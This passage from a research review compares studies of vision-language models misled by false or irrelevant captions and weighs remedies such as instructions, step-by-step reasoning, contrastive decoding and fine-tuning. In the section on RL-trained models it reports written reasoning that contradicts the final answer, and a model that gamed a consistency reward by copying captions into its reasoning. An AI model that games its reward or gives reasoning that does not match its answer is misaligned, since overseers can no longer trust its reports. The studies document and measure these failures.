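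The developer of a proprietary model can change how the service resizes images, add instructions that users don't see, or update the model without changing its name. A later test may then give a different result, and researchers can't tell which change caused it. The same can happen with open-weight models on a hosted service, and Lai and Huang ran all six of theirs that way in April and May 2026. But other researchers can download those models and repeat the test on a known version.

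Chen and colleagues list the same four accuracy figures under Gemini 2.5 Pro in one table and Gemini 1.5 Pro in another, so it is unclear which model they tested. This is probably a labelling mistake, but readers can't download either model to check because both are proprietary.

None of the six studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, so this comparison applies to earlier models. The newest proprietary models included are Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which Zhou and colleagues tested only with captions that don't answer the question. The closest result for false text that does answer the question is for GPT-5.5 in the chest X-ray benchmark by Lee, Kim and Choi, where misleading preliminary notes changed GPT-5.5's right answers about as often as they changed the average model's.

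## What reduces the errors

Telling a model to trust the image takes almost no effort and often helps when the added text gives a false answer. It didn't help on MoGround, where the captions don't answer the question. Fine-tuning on a mixture of useful and misleading captions takes more work, but it has reduced errors from both kinds of text, though in separate experiments. Any remedy that makes a model rely less on text can also make it lose the benefit of true text.

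Zhou and colleagues compared four remedies on the same seven open-weight models, using questions they had kept out of training. The last three columns show the average change in flip rate compared with no remedy.

| Remedy | Extra cost per question | Main set | Hand-written captions | Retrieved captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to judge from the image | One sentence | +10% | +4% | −1% |
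| Step-by-step reasoning | Up to 256 tokens of output | +57% | +20% | +158% |
| Contrastive decoding | A second run of the model | −27% | −19% | About 0 |
| Fine-tuning | None after training | −51% | −47% | −29% |

A large relative change has little absolute effect when the flip rate is low. Retrieved captions flipped only 2.6% of right answers to begin with, so a 29% reduction prevents fewer than one flip per hundred right answers.

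### Telling the model to trust the image

MoGround instructed the model to judge from the image if the image and caption disagreed, and to use the caption only if it clearly helped. The instruction also included a warning that the caption might be irrelevant.

The instruction probably had no effect on the models whose flip rates rose slightly. Without it, Qwen2.5-VL-3B changed 19 of 338 right answers on the main set, so its 15% increase is only about three answers. LLaVA-NeXT-8B's flip rate stayed the same.

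Instructions have worked better against text that gives a false answer. When Li and colleagues told models to consult the image first, the error rate fell by about a fifth, from 32.45% to 25.52%. A similar instruction nearly halved the number of correct answers that GPT-5.5 abandoned when given misleading notes on chest X-rays. The gain was small, however, when Deng and colleagues told Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image.

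The kind of text probably explains part of the difference. If a caption describes a red sail as blue, the model has two answers to choose from, and the instruction determines which one it should prefer. But if the caption describes the decorations in a ballroom and the question is about the colour of a flag, the caption doesn't conflict with the image, and the model is already trying to answer from the image. Captions like this mostly flip answers that had only a small margin over the alternatives, and an instruction doesn't make the flag easier to see.

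Model size could also matter, because the seven models in MoGround have at most 8 billion parameters and may follow such instructions less reliably than GPT-5.5 does. A fair test would give the same models the same instruction with both kinds of caption.

A stronger instruction to prioritise the image doesn't help every model, even when the text is false. The standard prompt that Lai and Huang used for their images of strange scenes already told models to prioritise the image. More forceful wording raised GPT-5.1's accuracy on these images from 7.9% to 50.5% and helped four of the other five models. On the 100 images with false text written by GPT-4o, it raised GPT-5.1's accuracy from 68% to 84%, but lowered accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 89% to 80%), Kimi K2.5 (from 88% to 83%) and Qwen3-VL Instruct (from 84% to 78%). These three models already did well with the standard prompt, so they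 had little to gain. With only 100 images, the smaller drops could be due to chance.

### Step-by-step reasoning

In MoGround, asking models to think before answering led captions to mislead them more often, even though thinking might give a model a chance to notice that a caption is irrelevant or wrong. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, for example, went from 5 flipped answers to 37 on the set with retrieved captions.

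The captions may not have caused all of these extra flips. Zhou and colleagues scored every remedy on the questions that a model had answered correctly from the image alone, without reasoning, so an answer that changed because of reasoning alone also counts as a flip. Reasoning lowered these models' accuracy on four standard benchmarks by 1.5 points on average. On questions about written passages, where the added material was an irrelevant image, accuracy fell by about 12 points each for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-NeXT-8B. Having the models reason about the image without a caption would show how much of the increase in flips comes from the captions.

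In Lai and Huang's test with the original false text, comparing the image and the text step by step helped three of the larger models (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-VL Thinking) but harmed the other three. Lai and Huang suggest that free reasoning can help a model use what the image shows, but also lets it justify what the text claims.

### Models trained to reason

Some developers use reinforcement learning to train VLMs to reason. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and training makes rewarded responses more likely. The reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right.

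Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested whether vision-language models finetuned with reinforcement learning resist misleading captions. They evaluated five models that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mainly on counting and spatial relations. They preceded each question with a sentence containing a randomly chosen wrong answer. For example, a question about the number of chairs in a picture might follow the sentence "This is an image with five chairs."

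These false captions lowered accuracy substantially, though more for some models than others. To check whether the extra sentence alone was responsible, Zhao and colleagues also tried the caption "This is an image," which hardly changed accuracy. Captions containing the right answer raised accuracy a lot, so the models were responding to the captions' content.

The researchers then added a disclaimer to the captions, such as "But I could be wrong." This recovered part of the accuracy lost to false captions, but it also removed part of the gain from correct ones. A disclaimer therefore makes models discount a caption whether or not it is true. That is useful if most captions are false, but it doesn't help a model tell which ones are.

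When Zhao and colleagues added the option "I'm not sure", the five models chose it for an average of only 0.3% to 9.9% of the questions with false captions. This suggests that the captions had misled the models, and not just left them unsure and forced to pick an answer. The models' accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Some loss is inevitable, since a model gets no credit for abstaining on a question it would have guessed right.

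Another experiment compared the reasoning models with the model they came from. Given a short description, such as a girl in a pink shirt eating at a table, the models had to draw a box around the right part of the picture. If the girl was on the left, the misleading sentence mentioned an object on the right. This sentence doesn't name the girl and could even be true, but it lowered the overlap between the models' boxes and the correct ones:

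| Model | Reduction in overlap |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the original model | 6% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% |
| SpaceR | 39% |
| Video-R1 | 52% |

All four reasoning models lost at least as much accuracy as the original model, and three lost more. They were trained on different data and with different methods, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning itself caused the larger losses, but it didn't prevent them.

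#### Reasoning that does not match the answer

Zhao and colleagues found that a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether a caption has misled it, because the reasoning and the answer sometimes disagree. In one example, the question is whether some books or some shelves are closer to the camera. The books are closer, but the caption puts the shelves in the foreground. ViGoRL-Spatial, one of the five models, followed the caption and answered "shelves". With a disclaimer after the caption, it answered "books", but its reasoning was still a long argument that the shelves were closer.

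In roughly 10% to 15% of all responses to false captions, the model gave the right answer but its written reasoning did not match that answer. Mismatches were more common when the researchers put the false claim at the start of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. The models that kept the highest accuracy in this test also had the most mismatches, so some of them reached the right answer by not following their written reasoning.

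A language model, Qwen3-32B, judged whether each answer matched the reasoning. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91.8% of 600 responses, which included some to false openings but none to false captions. In most of the disagreements, Qwen3-32B flagged a mismatch and the annotators did not, so the true mismatch rates may be a little lower.

Even when the reasoning agreed with the correct answer, it rarely explained why the caption was wrong. Most correct answers came from responses that described the image and never mentioned the caption. This works as long as the model ignores the caption, but in other cases the same models accepted a false caption completely.

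#### Recognising the conflict

Zhao and colleagues also tested four proprietary models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro). These models lost less accuracy than the open-weight models, and their answers matched their reasoning more often. They frequently detected that the caption and the image disagreed, but they didn't always resolve the conflict. In one case, a model described a cooler as a "bucket" to make it fit the caption.

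When a caption contradicted the image, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the image in one case and the caption in another. The first image showed a cat next to its own reflection, with a caption that mentioned two cats. The model identified one as a reflection and correctly answered "1". The second image showed four bananas, with a caption that mentioned zero. The model counted all four, but then treated the caption as a premise of the puzzle and answered "0".

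The prompt may have encouraged that second answer, because it gave the caption and then the question without labelling the caption. A person who read "This is an image with zero bananas. How many bananas are in the image?" might also suspect a trick. Labelling the caption and asking what the image shows would remove this ambiguity with little effort.

### Reading the image before the text

Another approach is to withhold the added text until the model has described the image. Lai and Huang did this with two calls to the same model. In the first, the model gets the image and the question and writes a report of what it sees. In the second, it gets the question, the report and the added text, and gives the final answer.

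In the first call, the model writes a report on the image before it reads the text. If the image shows someone eating soup with a fork and the text mentions a spoon, the report should mention the fork. In the second call, the model is instructed to prefer the report if it contradicts the text and the report's confidence is above 0.7. The model may rely on the text or on general knowledge if that confidence is below 0.4, or if the report describes the relevant detail as not visible.

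To find out which part of the procedure matters, Lai and Huang also scored the report by itself, and ran a version in which the model saw the text in both calls. These are the accuracies on the 499 strange images with the original false text:

| Model | Image and text together | Report alone | Two calls, text in both | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 49.7% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
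| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7% | 54.9% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Thinking | 41.7% | 35.9% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 39.7% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.3% | 32.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 77.8% | 48.3% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

The full procedure raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 76 points. A version that showed the text in both calls raised it by about 56 points, and hiding the text from the first call added another 20.5. Hiding the text had much less effect on the other models, adding between 3.5 and 8.2 points for four of them and lowering Kimi K2.5's accuracy by about 5. So the models got most of the benefit even without reading the image before the text.

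Much of the improvement seems to come from the instructions for weighing the image description against the text, not simply from using two calls. When GPT-5.1 described the image in one call and answered in another, without the full set of rules for settling conflicts, it scored only 11.8%. It scored 73.5% with a prompt that asked it to keep the evidence from the image and the text separate.

The second call gives the model a false sentence and no new information about the image, yet accuracy was 20 to 44 points higher than for the report alone. This may be partly because a report describes a scene without giving a clear answer, and the second call turns that description into an answer. Lai and Huang acknowledge that their comparison can't separate this effect from better handling of the conflict.

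The contrast between the report and the text may also make it clearer that the question is about this image, not about what people usually do. This explanation is consistent with the finding that five of the six models scored higher in the full procedure with false text than with true text, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 (79.9% against 67.7%). If the procedure only helped models weigh the two sources, they should have given at least as many right answers with true text.

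The procedure also lowered the accuracy of some models. With the original false text, Qwen3-VL Instruct lost almost 10 points. With GPT-4o's false text, Qwen3-VL Instruct and Kimi K2.5 each lost 16 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 4, while GPT-5.1 still gained 17. Kimi K2.5 followed the original false text more often under the procedure (29.1%) than when it saw the image and text together (23.0%). Lai and Huang suggest that the text helps some models interpret the image, so hiding it removes useful guidance.

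Every question needs two calls, and each answer could use up to 2,048 tokens instead of 1,024. The larger limit may account for some of the gain for a model that reasons at length, such as Qwen3-VL Thinking.

### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding also runs the model twice, but it combines the scores for the possible answers instead of having the model write a report. One run has the image and the text, and the other has only the text. The difference between the two shows what the image contributed, and the method gives that contribution extra weight:

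adjusted score = score with both + strength × (score with both − score with text alone)

Suppose the caption calls the red sail in the photograph blue. Given both the image and the caption, the model scores "blue" at 2.0 and "red" at 1.5. Given the caption alone, it scores "blue" at 2.0 and "red" at 0.3, so the image has added 1.2 to "red" and nothing to "blue". A strength of 0.5 adds half of that contribution to the original scores, which raises "red" to 2.1 and leaves "blue" at 2.0, so the model now answers "red".

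Zhou and colleagues used a version called M3ID, which makes this adjustment only when the model's confidence in its answer is below a threshold. They chose the threshold and the strength of the adjustment on separate questions, allowing only settings that lowered overall accuracy by at most half a point. M3ID was the only remedy besides fine-tuning to lower the average flip rate on the main and hand-written sets, but it didn't help with retrieved captions.

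The second run roughly doubles the computation for a one-letter answer. The method also requires access to the model's scores, which many proprietary services don't provide. And because it favours whatever the image contributes, it can push a model away from the right answer when that answer is in the text. With the method, irrelevant images flipped more of the right answers to questions about written passages. The increase was 0.6 percentage points in one of the two models with reported results and 2.0 in the other.

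### Fine-tuning on misleading captions

Zhou and colleagues got their best results by training the models on MoGround itself. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. The training set had 2,050 questions, 1,252 of them about images. What the model saw during training depended on where the answer was:

- For questions about images, it saw no caption half of the time, the real caption about a quarter of the time, and a false caption about a quarter of the time.
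- For questions about captions, it always saw both the caption and the image. These questions counted double, and a penalty kept the model's answers close to those of the original model.

Gemini 3 Flash wrote the false captions. It changed only the detail the question asked about, so that the caption supported the wrong option most easily confused with the right one. The model being trained therefore had to learn when to doubt a caption and when to use it.

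After training, the researchers added the adapter to the original model at reduced strength:

new parameters = original parameters + strength × learned change

They tried strengths up to 1.5 and chose 0.5. The flip rate was lowest between 0.5 and 0.75 and then rose again, while general ability kept falling, by as much as 10.3 points in the worst case at 1.5. At 0.5, the flip rate fell on all three test sets for all seven models, by an average of 51% on the main set, 47% on the hand-written captions and 29% on the retrieved ones. Accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by only 0.1 points on average, and the changes for individual models ranged from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.9. Once merged, the adapter adds no computation when the model answers a question.

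The benefit varies between models and formats. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the flip rate on the hand-written captions fell by only 4%. When models answered in their own words instead of choosing an option, the average reductions were 39%, 24% and 11% for the three sets.

Part of the improvement may have little to do with captions. The adapter cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's 12.6% flip rate on the main test set by 38%, or just under 5 percentage points. Because the model gets about 46% of the image questions right from the image alone, that saves about 2 answers in every 100 image questions. But its accuracy over the whole test set, with both inputs, rose by 7.2 points, so the adapter must also have taught it to answer this kind of question better, and models that read images better tend to flip less anyway.

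The adapter may well help against captions that state false answers, the kind used to mislead the models in training, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this either. Their test captions were meant not to answer the question.

Two other teams trained models to resist text that gives a false answer. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions with varied added text and found that this reduced the models' bias towards text.

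Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning, again starting from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They trained it on about 47,000 spatial-relation and counting questions, plus 2,100 geometry problems. Each time a spatial or counting question came up, one of four things could be added to it, each with a 10% chance: a false caption, a correct caption, a false opening to the model's reasoning, or a correct opening. Otherwise the question stayed unchanged. The researchers included correct captions because a model trained only on false ones could learn to reject every caption without using the image.

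With this mixture, models were nearly as accurate with false captions as without them. Models trained on the same questions without added text still did much worse when a caption was false. The mixed training helped less against a false opening to the model's own reasoning, perhaps because models tend to continue reasoning they have already begun. A serious caveat is that repeating the training with a different random seed sometimes changed the results more than changing the training data did.

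Training on mixed captions didn't stop the model's reasoning from becoming less consistent with its answers. The researchers therefore gave the full reward only if the answer was right and matched the reasoning. This kept the two consistent, but combining it with mixed captions made training unstable. The easiest way to earn the reward was to copy a correct caption into the reasoning and repeat it as the answer, and the model then copied false captions too. When a caption wrongly identified carrot sticks as celery, this model repeated "celery sticks", while the one trained only with mixed captions described the picture and answered "carrot sticks".

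### The cost of ignoring useful text

The surest way to stop a caption from misleading a model is to remove it, but then the model also loses the captions that would have helped. The accuracies that Deng and colleagues measured on everyday photographs allow a rough estimate of when this is worthwhile. A true description raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's accuracy by 12.8 points and a false one lowered it by 50.8. If every caption either states the right answer or a wrong one, leaving captions out pays off once more than this share of them is false:

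12.8 ÷ (12.8 + 50.8) ≈ 20%

For Qwen2-VL-7B, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 17%. If a smaller share of the captions is false, both models would answer more questions correctly with the captions than without them, though the false ones would still cause some errors. The threshold also depends on how serious each mistake is. In a hospital, one error that a caption introduces may matter more than one that a caption corrects.

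Captions can't simply be removed if some questions depend on them. Zhou and colleagues repair flipped answers by inserting the model's internal state from the image-only run. When they applied this repair to every question, accuracy fell by 27 to 70 points on questions whose answers were in the text. They also trained a detector to pick out the answers that needed the repair, but repairing only the answers it picked removed just 2% to 22% of the flips.

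Even the adapter involves a trade-off. On the set with retrieved material, it lowered LLaVA-NeXT-8B's flip rate on image questions by 39%, or only about 0.9 percentage points because the rate was already low. On questions about written passages, the share of right answers flipped by an irrelevant image rose by 2.4 points, more than the rate on image questions fell. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the decrease was about 0.6 points and the increase was 0.3.

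A test that contains only misleading captions would miss these losses and favor the model that rejects captions most often. Lai and Huang recommend trying a remedy on a small sample matched to the model and to the source of the text. If that sample contains true, false and irrelevant captions in roughly the proportions expected in use, overall accuracy will show whether the remedy is worth using.
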